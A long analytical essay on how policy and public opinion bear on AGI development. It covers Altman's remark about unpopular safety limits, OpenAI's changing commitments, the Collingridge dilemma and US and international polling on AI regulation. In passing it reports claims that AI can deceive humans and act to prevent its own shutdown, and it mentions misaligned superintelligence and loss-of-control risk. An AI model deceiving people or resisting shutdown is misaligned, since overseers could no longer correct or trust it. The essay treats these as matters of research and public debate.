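# How public policy and public opinion shape the path to AGI, and why some safety limits are unpopular

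## The claim that policy and opinion will shape AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level, though definitions vary and there is no agreed test for it. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, is one of a few firms building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available. It describes its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Which systems these firms build, how fast they build them, and on what terms the public gets them depend on engineering and money, but also on laws, voters, customers and the restrictions that firms place on their own products.

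In *Three Observations*, a short essay posted on 9 February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that public policy and collective opinion "matter a lot" to how AGI enters society, and that some safety limits will be unpopular. World leaders and technology executives were then gathering in Paris for the AI Action Summit, where possible regulation was among the topics, according to BGR's *Sam Altman on how life will change once AGI steals your job* (2025). Altman's two claims are hard to test, even though they sound obvious, because he did not say which limits he meant, who would dislike them or who would impose them.

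### What Altman wrote

Altman's argument starts from the claim that, technically, "the road in front of us looks fairly clear". He supports it with three economic observations. The first is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly computing power and data. With intelligence as I, resources as R and a constant k, that gives I = k log R, or R = e^(I/k), so each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the resources needed by the same factor. Spending on that scale pays off only if the value of the extra intelligence keeps up. Altman's second observation is that the value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop. The third is that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, compared with a change of about 1.6-fold a year under Moore's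 law, which he puts at a doubling every 18 months.

These claims come from a man whose company needs a great deal of capital. The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* suggested that the essay could double as "a soothing pill for investors". The road also stays clear only while money, chips and electricity keep arriving, and governments and local communities have some say over whether they do.

Altman next says that policy and opinion matter to "how we should integrate AGI into society", a narrower claim than most paraphrases suggest. He does not invite the public here to decide whether to build AGI or how quickly. (By June 2026 he had changed his position on speed. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wanted an international body able to slow frontier development when needed.) He then gives one reason for OpenAI's habit of frequent early releases, which is that people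 and AI can adapt to each other along the way. He does not list the other reasons.

Altman mentions only in passing that "some major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety" will probably be unpopular. His main point is that the direction should still be towards individual empowerment, including more open-sourcing. For AI models, open-sourcing usually means publishing the trained parameters, or open weights, so that anyone can run and alter the model. The alternative he describes is authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance.

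Two years earlier, OpenAI's longer essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) had warned of both an autocratic regime and a misaligned superintelligence, meaning a system that is far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. The 2025 essay does not mention the second danger, which matters to its argument. Wider access looks like the safe direction if the main danger is a state that monopolises AI, but it can make things worse if a model might itself do great harm or help a malicious user do so.

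### Which limits, and unpopular with whom

In the 2023 document, OpenAI expected its decisions to need "more caution than many users would like". Its 2025 wording, "unpopular", doesn't specify who would object.

A charitable reader can fill the gap with OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published the following month. It says that OpenAI might one day encounter models whose risks outweigh their benefits. OpenAI would then probably test them in secure settings, and might restrict them to trusted users or release tools that the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Any of these would annoy customers who wanted the full model. On this reading, Altman was giving fair warning of real safeguards. The 2023 text supports this reading, because OpenAI said there that it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefit and harm shifted.

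One critic online read the same words differently. In this reading, the coming limits would be things like models refusing requests and OpenAI being secretive by holding back its newest models, telling the public little about them, and not publishing weights. OpenAI would present all of this as safety, and people would be angry at safety rather than at Altman. A still harsher interpretation, based on the word "decisions", is that the unpopular thing would be pressing ahead with AGI against the public's wishes.

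The essay alone is not enough to determine which reading is right, and one restriction can serve both purposes: withholding a dangerous model also keeps its workings from competitors. Telling the two purposes apart would require evidence from outside the company, including a stated hazard, a condition for lifting the restriction, and someone independent who can check both. OpenAI's promises about outside review therefore matter, and they have changed.

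### Outside review and democratic decision, 2023 to 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles*, signed by Altman (2026). It lists five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They differ most from the 2023 document on who checks the company and who makes decisions.

| Subject | *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) | *Our principles* (April 2026) |
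|---|---|---|
| Review of models | Independent audits before release; at some point, perhaps, review before training | No mention |
| Computing power | The most advanced developers may need to agree to limit its growth | No limit; a defence of "buying huge amounts of compute" |
| Stopping | Public standards for halting a training run or withdrawing a model | Periods of work with governments and other developers before "proceeding further" |
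| Governments | Insight into training runs above a certain scale | Collaboration, with no mention of training runs |
| The public | "Public consultation for major decisions" | "Key decisions" through democratic processes, "not just made by AI labs" |

The democratic promise grew while the procedures thinned out. An audit before release either happens or it doesn't, and an outsider can tell which. A commitment that key decisions go through "democratic processes" is grander, but Altman names no body and no vote, and he doesn't say whether OpenAI would have to obey the result. (OpenAI has run consultations of its own, which are a different thing from handing over a decision.)

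The new principles also lack any version of an older pledge, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and the 2023 document still cited that clause as a safeguard.

OpenAI still supports outside review. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) asked Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate the most capable models and to set up a system of independent assessors. It also backed state laws on safety reporting, whistleblowers and developers' accountability. The request came with the condition that a comprehensive federal framework, once it exists, should override state laws on the same risks. This condition, known as pre-emption,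 suits the company. OpenAI had previously said that developers should submit to outside review, and it now wants government to organise that review. Until a government does so, OpenAI's commitment is weaker than the one it made in 2023.

When OpenAI released a set of economic policy ideas in April 2026 for people to "choose among through the democratic process", Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that some critics called them a cover for "regulatory nihilism". The fifth principle also drew suspicion because, as The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observed, it reserves the right to change course. Altman's example is that OpenAI may have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which is the closest the 2026 text comes to the unpopular limits of 2025. He also promises to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and to relax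 constraints as evidence comes in. This rule is clearer than anything in the earlier essay, though OpenAI still judges the evidence.

### Iterative deployment and the Collingridge dilemma

Across all these documents, OpenAI has kept the same strategy of iterative deployment, which means releasing systems early and often so that society and the technology can adjust to each other. The company releases a model, watches how people use it, fixes problems and applies the lessons to the next, stronger model. OpenAI argued in 2023 that this lets people work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low" and avoids situations with only one chance to get things right.

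The strategy addresses a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), whether or not OpenAI meant it to. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out Collingridge's example of the car in detail. In 1908, when the car's design was still easy to change, nobody could have foreseen smog or the problems with leaded petrol. Once the damage was clear, so many other things depended on cars that changing cars meant changing those things too.

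Collingridge thought better prediction was hopeless, so he looked for decisions that people can easily correct. He called these corrigible and set three conditions: people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo that damage quickly and cheaply. Iterative deployment does well on the first condition but less well on the other two.

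Millions of users will find faults that no laboratory test would. But finding them after release means people are exposed to the harm before anyone regulates it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research finding that many risks of generative AI became apparent only once the systems were in wide use.

The sharpest objection is to the condition about damage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, argued in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025) that if there is a decent chance of extinction, a developer should wait until it knows how to avoid it. No one would survive extinction to learn from it. OpenAI's reply, in effect, is that progress is continuous, so developers can learn something about each model from the one before it. The two sides disagree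 about whether small failures give warning of large ones. Gradual release is a reasonable way to gather evidence if they do, but not if a dangerous ability or motive can appear without a milder version first. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "not definitive for future systems".

Reversal is the hardest condition to meet because deployment creates the dependence that Collingridge feared. Customers build their work around each release, and a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes a similar point about AI in critical infrastructure, where operators may recognise the harm only after it is serious. Early release therefore teaches people more about a system but makes it harder to control, which is worthwhile only if somebody uses that knowledge while control is still possible.

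Croy objects that Collingridge's remedy, correctability, costs money, and that without some ability to predict harm nobody can say how much of it is worth paying for. He proposes predicting by degrees, with more caution as particular dangers become foreseeable. Testing a model before release is an attempt at this kind of prediction, which is why the audits of 2023 mattered. The sociologists of technology Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that Collingridge wanted people outside the dominant industries to have influence over technology, and that he preferred many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI is close to the opposite of what he preferred. Genus and Stirling also warn that discussions of responsible innovation tend to focus on how to carry out a course already chosen and neglect which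 course to choose. Altman's phrase about how to "integrate" AGI is open to the same criticism.

### Testing the claim on real limits

Governments, the public and developers can all influence how AI develops. Governments can demand safety reports, test models, restrict chip exports and choose what their own agencies buy. Where they pass no rules, oversight falls largely to courts applying older law, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The public can vote, protest, respond to surveys and consultations, or switch to a competitor's product. Desmarais reports that some ChatGPT users switched after OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War in February 2026. Developers decide what their models refuse to do, who can use them and when, and they lobby over the laws that bind them.

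Altman's word "unpopular" covers limits disliked by any of three groups, and the evidence differs for each. Users notice a limit in the product and complain or cancel. The general public includes people who never use AI but live with its effects. Surveys and elections are the evidence for public opinion, which includes both the side people favour and the issue's salience, meaning how much it matters to them when they vote or act. Industry and officeholders express their objections through lobbying, delays and vetoes. These groups can disagree, as when a law that most voters like fails because companies dislike it, or when a refusal infuriates subscribers but suits everyone else.

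Five questions bring a particular limit down to facts:

1. Who decided?
2. What did the affected people want, and how does anyone know?
3. What did the limit cost, and whom?
4. What did the developer's commercial plans require?
5. What changed in development or deployment?

OpenAI set a safety limit in 2019 when it announced GPT-2, a language model, but at first held it back for fear of misuse. The company made this decision alone. *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (Fortune, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, recalled many security experts thanking OpenAI for its caution, though this doesn't show what anyone else thought. Outside researchers and programmers had to wait for the model. The delay threatened little of OpenAI's revenue because the company had no commercial product at the time.

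People still disagree about what the GPT-2 episode changed. In its March 2025 post on safety and alignment, OpenAI called holding the model back "outsized caution" and attributed it to the company's earlier belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. Brundage replied within days that the release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI put the model out in stages and shared lessons at each one. He objected that the post shifted the burden of proof onto anyone urging caution, who would first have to produce overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. Altman still wrote in 2026 that the fear was "obviously in retrospect" misplaced, but had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

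## What the public says it wants

In American surveys, most people say AI is moving too fast, and most want the government to do more about it, so the general public doesn't seem to dislike safety limits on AI. It is harder to tell whether people would still want more government action if they had to give something up for it, because most survey questions don't mention any trade-offs.

### Too fast, and too little regulation

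The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly". Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither.

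The centre uses a standing panel. Its recruiters pick households at random from a list covering about 97% of American homes, then contact them by mail, email, telephone and in person (AP-NORC, 2026). Every household on the list has a known chance of selection, and the margin of error depends on that. Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, where people sign themselves up and the pollster weights their answers to match the population's mix of ages, races and other characteristics. Weighting can make up for a shortage of older men, but not if the older men who join survey panels think differently from those who don't.

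Most respondents in three polls said AI is moving too quickly, and the polling method seems to make little difference to that result. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a figure of 63% from a survey of 17–23 February. In a Fox News poll reported by Bevan in *To AI or Not To AI?*, six in ten voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. The highest figure is 71%, from an Economist/YouGov poll covered in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). YouGov's panel is opt-in, according to its description of a later poll in the same series (YouGov, 2026), and that may account for some of the difference.

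Pew also offered "not sure", and 16% took it. Only 19% in its survey found the pace about right and 2% too slow, both well below AP-NORC's figures, yet the share answering "too quickly" was almost the same. People who get an explicit way out seem to come from the contented and the impatient, and the worried majority stays put. (Seven months separate the two surveys, so this is a guess.)

For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers phoned 1,397 adults on randomly dialled numbers in March 2026 and asked whether AI was moving faster than they had expected. 51% said yes. This is a different question from whether AI is moving too fast, because a person can be surprised by the speed of AI and delighted with it.

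The answer "too fast" also doesn't show what people want done. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though there was also optimism about scientific advances.

Most Americans also think the government has done too little to regulate AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens, conducted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania between 17 February and 20 March 2026. In it, 65% said the government had done too little, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Even among the small group who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% said "too little". Quinnipiac found that a higher share, 74%, thought the government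 was not doing enough, probably in part because its question had no middle answer like Annenberg's "about the right amount".

Public opinion of AI has become more negative. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Quinnipiac respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less favorable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

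### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

Asking people whether they want more regulation is a crude test, since "regulation" can mean nearly anything. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, a method that works out what people value from the choices they make between packages. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. A typical pair looked like this:

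| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: to strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it applies | National level | International level |

Somebody who picks Proposal 1 may care about safety, trust governments more than firms, or want the rules made at home, and a single choice can't show which. But the computer assigned the features at random, so across the experiment safety appeared as often with technology firms as with governments, and as often with international rules as with national ones. Averaged over around 128,000 choices, the effects of the other features cancel out. If people still choose the safety proposals more often, the word "safety" must be the cause.

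People favored proposals for safety over proposals for innovation by 12 percentage points. One proposal in every pair has to win, so the average win rate is 50%, and the gap means that safety proposals won about 56% of their contests and innovation proposals about 44%. These figures slightly understate the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in roughly three pairs out of seven. In the other pairs, safety beat innovation by about 60% to 40%. The 12-point gap was about four times as large as the preference for rules written by governments over rules written by firms, or for international over national rules.

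A result of 60 to 40 is a clear win, but it is well below the 80% that safety gets in some American polls. Several things could explain the difference. The conjoint pools seven countries, and the American preference for safety was among the strongest. Some people click through surveys without reading, which shrinks any gap, and the main analysis included people who had failed an attention check (the findings held without them). But people in the conjoint also had to weigh safety alongside other features, as they would with a real law, and this probably made safety count for less.

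In India, by contrast, people preferred safety only modestly. In China the effect pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), meaning that if Chinese respondents had no real preference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about 7% of the time. Yet China was among the three countries where people agreed most strongly that AI needs regulation, so people can want rules without putting safety ahead of growth. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in both countries may be keener on growth through technology. Respondents in China also preferred national to international rules, and Americans had no clear preference, which complicates any plan that depends on agreement between the two leading AI powers.

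The study also made an exploratory comparison between an elite (people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job) and everyone else. The elite favoured safety over innovation less strongly, and government over technology firms more strongly. If this result holds up, and if ministers and executives share the elite's views, they will tend to underestimate how much the wider public wants caution. Left–right ideology made no difference to which proposals people chose.

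The experiment has two limits that matter for AGI. First, it asked about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and people may feel differently about a far more general system. Second, the proposals didn't state what respondents would give up by choosing them, and "people's safety" is more concrete than "technological innovation." Lundgren and Tallberg tried to correct for this by opening each block of questions with a matched account of benefits and risks, such as productivity and job losses, but these accounts didn't give the trade-offs of each proposal.

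### Polls from groups that want regulation

The most striking poll results in public debate often come from organisations that advocate a position. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that polls on AI and advocates oversight, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10–11 June 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to steer technology away from extreme risks, published a survey of 2,000 adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Both groups publish enough detail for anyone to check how they got their results.

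The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%. The report describes its central questions as including the counterargument, but the full wording of this one, in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), doesn't support that description. The option for standards mentions preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, but no downsides. The other option leaves all responsibility for illegal use with users. Given this wording, the wide margin is perhaps unsurprising.

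Other questions in the same survey do include opposing arguments. One, about government testing of advanced models for national security risks, included a warning that testing might give officials too much influence over companies and slow American AI. In response, 59% supported testing and 23% opposed it. The warning may not explain the whole 19-point drop, because the policy was also different, but one would expect less support when a question includes an opposing argument. Across eight versions of the oversight question, support never fell below 59%.

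The survey's most useful result is that support for a temporary AI ban depended on the alternative. As the institute described it, the ban would make it illegal to build AI more powerful than today's until research had proved such systems safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The same people answered both questions in the same sitting, and the wording was nearly identical. (Support for a ban on local data centres likewise fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules.) The institute interprets the 63% as a rejection of no regulation more than a call for prohibition, and that seems right.

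Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports 64% support for an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, but its question offered no competing option. Campaigners and their opponents can therefore truthfully cite very different levels of American support for a halt, nearly two-thirds and only a fifth respectively.

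The Future of Life Institute's survey is especially useful because it asked about something like AGI. Most polls ask about "AI" and leave respondents to think of chatbots, self-driving cars or other recent news. This survey described "expert-level" AI, able to match skilled humans across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI, well beyond the best humans. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, reports that 30% chose "never".

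Survey respondents need some description of a technology that doesn't exist yet, and its wording influences their answers. The description of superhuman AI covered both enormous benefits and extreme risks. Respondents also read that many researchers thought the jump from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks.

Respondents then rated each approach to AI separately, so they could support more than one. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had 73% support, and regulation like that for pharmaceuticals had about as much. Much lighter regulation, like that for software, was also among the three most popular approaches, ahead of the pause. Many people must therefore have supported incompatible approaches.

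Two of the survey's conclusions go further than its answers support. In one, the institute presents the 5% who wanted advanced AI developed "as quickly as possible" as the only support for the status quo. But respondents could also choose development through normal business processes, which describes the status quo better. In Bryson Gillette's profiles, 17% accepted either answer for expert-level AI and 16% did for superhuman AI. That is still a small minority, but about three times the 5% the institute presents.

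The survey also found that people who knew more about AI wanted tighter rules. Its knowledge test covered what AI can already do, and the correct answers included that AI can deceive humans and can act to prevent its own shutdown, so scores partly reflect how alarmed people were about AI. The pattern is weaker with other measures of knowledge. Frequent users, self-described experts and people working in technology held views closer to those of low scorers. They wanted regulation but were more open to a role for the companies.

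Agree-or-disagree questions need similar caution, because people tend to agree with the statements they are given. The AI Policy Institute found 86% in favour of a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems and 6% opposed, 84% agreeing that Congress should address the risk of losing control, and 82% agreeing that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. An off switch seems hard to oppose. The item on Congress asserts that the risk is serious and then asks for action, so a respondent cannot accept one part and reject the other.

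Even so, the advocates' polls give results similar to those of other polls. Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants to keep America ahead in technology and might be expected to favor the opposite result. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. The AI Policy Institute defends its panel by pointing to a 2023 exercise in which YouGov repeated some of its questions and got similar results. This offers some reassurance, but both panels are opt-in, so both could be wrong.

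### Who should make the rules

In two polls, about six in ten voters wanted government rather than industry to lead AI regulation. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, taken on 12–15 December 2025, that asked who should regulate AI. The poll split government into three options, so the technology industry came first with 28%, even though a combined 61% chose state governments (26%), Congress (24%) or the president (11%). Six months later, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between government-led and company-led standards, and they preferred government-led ones by 62% to 24%.

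Polling on whether federal law should pre-empt state AI laws can be read in two ways. The AI Policy Institute stresses that only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI. Another 20% would let states set their own rules, and 50% would let them regulate until Congress passes federal legislation. The institute adds the last two groups together and finds 70% for some state authority. Adding the 50% to the 16% instead gives 66% who would accept federal rules replacing state ones, provided that the federal rules exist. Both majorities depend on the 50%, who seem to want AI regulated without minding much who does it.

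More people want independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release than want the government or the companies themselves to do it. In the Gallup survey, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies. Respondents could choose more than one.

Breakdowns by age are much less dependable than the totals. In the Fox poll of December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want a slower pace. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes another Fox poll by the same two firms, of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May 2026, in which 88% of over-65s but only 66% of under-30s put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. AP-NORC found young people more worried about speed, while the AI Policy Institute found them much less concerned about AI in general. Young people may dislike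 the pace of change but expect less from regulation, or the subgroups may be too small to compare reliably, since some in the AI Policy Institute's poll contain only about 200 people.

### Putting a price on safety

Safety rules may delay a useful product, raise its price or let a rival country get ahead, and a few surveys have tried to include these drawbacks in their questions.

| Survey | The cautious choice | The alternative | Result |
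|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | Keep safety and security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Balara (Fox News, December 2025) | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Balara (Fox News, May 2026) | Protect the public interest | Promote innovation | 80% to 19% |
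| AI Policy Institute (June 2026) | Support shared safety standards with other countries | Oppose them, after a warning that China might press on unrestricted | 55% to 26% |

Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that only 23% of respondents in a Harris poll for Axios wanted companies to develop AI quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if that meant mistakes along the way.

The cautious option wins in every one of these polls, but the questions describe the downsides of caution only mildly. Developing AI "more slowly" doesn't sound like a loss unless respondents know what they would be waiting for. The December 2025 Fox question included staying ahead of China as a reason for speed, but not the claim that a careful country would fall behind, so respondents could reasonably hope for both caution and a lead over China.

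In the Gallup survey, 79% also considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If everyone was asked both questions, at least 59% must have wanted both the rules and the lead. Those wishes are consistent, but the answers don't show which one these people would give up.

How much Americans seem to care about leading in AI depends on the answer choices a poll offers. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 77% thought it at least somewhat important for their country to be the world leader in AI, close to Gallup's 79%, but only 43% thought it extremely or very important, and 22% extremely important. In AP-NORC's September poll, slightly fewer than half of adults gave high priority to competing with China, while about eight in ten did so for keeping AI under human control. Donald Trump has opposed a slowdown because he says China would gain from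 it, and these figures suggest that this argument persuades officeholders more than the public. It still seems to sway some people, since support for shared international standards was 55% in a question that mentioned China, and 49% among Republicans.

Public support for safety limits may be weaker where the limits could delay medical advances. Annenberg asked about seven areas of life, and medical research was the only one where a majority, 57%, expected AI to do good. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, a larger share than endorsed any of the reasons against. But respondents rated the benefits and the risks on separate lists, so they didn't have to choose between curing diseases and limiting AI for safety.

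Quinnipiac came closest to forcing that choice. It asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 14% wanted to rely on the human alone, which means accepting more errors to keep AI out. Only 3% wanted the AI alone. Most people, 81%, chose a combination of the two, which the pollsters offered without mentioning its cost.

A conjoint experiment could measure how long a delay in medical progress people would accept for the sake of AI safety. Researchers would add a fourth feature to each proposal, such as a delay of six months, two years or five years before a new cancer treatment reaches patients, and see how long the delay must be before proposals for safety begin to lose. None of the surveys above measures this, so "80% want safety even if AI develops more slowly" shows only which way people lean.

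### How much it matters to them

Salience is even harder to judge from these polls. In the Fox poll of May 2026, 40% of voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% called it very urgent. But the question covered only AI, and voters may consider other issues extremely urgent too. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect that without planning to change their own vote.

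A memo from the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) gathers polls favourable to regulation. In one of them, 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large. The question includes a reason for the position and apparently leaves out the candidate's views on taxes, abortion and petrol prices. To find out how much AI matters to voters, pollsters have to compare it with other issues, by asking people to name the country's most important problem or to rank AI in a list. Elections also make voters weigh AI against other issues, though less neatly, and the midterms of November 2026 were the first major elections in which AI featured prominently.

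Annenberg measured opinion more indirectly, by asking whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have done better or worse than Trump in eight areas of policy. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", the largest share for any area. The gap between the parties was also the smallest, at 65 points, compared with 75 or more on immigration, inflation and the economy. The centre attributes this to the issue being new. The result is encouraging for anyone hoping for a law that both parties can support, but it may equally mean that AI has not yet mattered enough for voters to take sides, in which case the agreement could fade once the parties start to fight over it.

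Surveys have established the direction of public opinion about as firmly as surveys can. The American public favors caution in random samples, in opt-in panels, and in polls paid for by safety campaigners, a think tank devoted to competitiveness, and Fox News. That counts against Altman's warning if "unpopular" means unpopular with the general public. But almost every limit in these questions falls on a company, so the respondent gets the protection while someone else does the paperwork and loses the sales. A subscriber loses something himself when a limit makes his chatbot turn down a request or removes a feature he liked, and a person can want strict rules for AI companies and still be furious when that happens.

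## Three earlier technologies that public opposition restricted

Public opposition has held back technologies, sometimes for a few months and sometimes permanently. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, listed many examples in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). This section covers three of them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, restricted recombinant DNA research, Austria restricted nuclear power, and the European Union restricted genetically modified food, with very different results. In each case public opinion was only one of the causes, which also included party tactics, a reactor accident and money.

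### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, 1976–77

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974, when the technique was a few years old, leading molecular biologists feared that it might create new pathogens and asked their colleagues to put off some experiments. Many of them met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to work out safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, based its guidelines on these rules. The guidelines ranked laboratories by how securely they contained their organisms, from P1 (least secure) to P4 (most secure).

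Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. Some of its own biologists objected, a local weekly put the dispute on its cover, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had long made a point of fighting Harvard, called a public hearing for 23 June 1976. Scheffler (2025) explains in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Vellucci also shifted the debate over recombinant DNA from the scientists' question of how to run laboratories to public health, over which Massachusetts cities had broad legal powers.

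The council voted 5–4 on 7 July for a three-month moratorium, which was extended to about seven months. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an account by critics of the research, the moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments, but Scheffler describes it as a ban on all recombinant DNA work in the city.

Meanwhile, a new Cambridge Experimentation Review Board studied the risks. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He picked residents, including a nun, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and two doctors. He decided against a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutrals because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also decided against a panel of scientists, since the dispute had started among scientists and he doubted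 that he could find any without a settled view. The board wasn't entirely free of prior views, however, as Scheffler describes one member, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, as aligned with Science for the People.

The board could hire consultants and request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' own safety committees. It met twice a week through the autumn. Harvard and MIT scientists explained their experiments to the board, which also held public debates over competing safety proposals, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*. Cambridge Day (2026) compares the board to a jury hearing both sides.

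In January 1977 the board recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions. According to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, the most important was probably a rule that P3 experiments use a strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside the laboratory. George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's work. In February the council turned the recommendations into an ordinance, which also banned P4 work and set up a permanent city committee to oversee the universities' safety committees.

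The restrictions hindered researchers. The Nobel Prize-winning biologist David Baltimore complained that the ordinance forbade experiments that the NIH allowed, and the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took his gene cloning to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. But the moratorium itself had little effect on Harvard, because its new laboratory would not have been ready until May or June 1977. It affected MIT more, because MIT already had P3 laboratories.

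The companies that came next liked the rules. In 1980 Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found, was looking for an American site close to Harvard and MIT. Its managers worried, with reason, more about neighbouring towns that had no rules than about Cambridge, where the fight was over. When another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried to open in Somerville next door, 200 residents came to question it, the city refused a permit, and the firm gave up on the site. Biogen even helped to revive the Cambridge ordinance, which the city had repealed by accident in 1978.

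In 1981 the council passed a version covering private firms by 8 votes to 1, with Vellucci opposed. The Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled that, a year later, Vellucci promised to "roast" the company in public but said privately that he wanted it in Cambridge for the jobs and taxes. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there, according to Cambridge Day.

Historians disagree about how much of this the ordinance caused. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that strict rules unexpectedly created a friendly environment for business and anchored the industry. Scheffler's explanation is that laboratories were expensive to build, and lenders and landlords asked the city for proof that it had approved a firm. Krimsky, however, thought the national trend towards lighter regulation soon overtook the local debates. California's industry also grew quickly,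 under looser rules. The ordinance may explain why firms chose Cambridge over Somerville, but the universities better explain why they came to the area.

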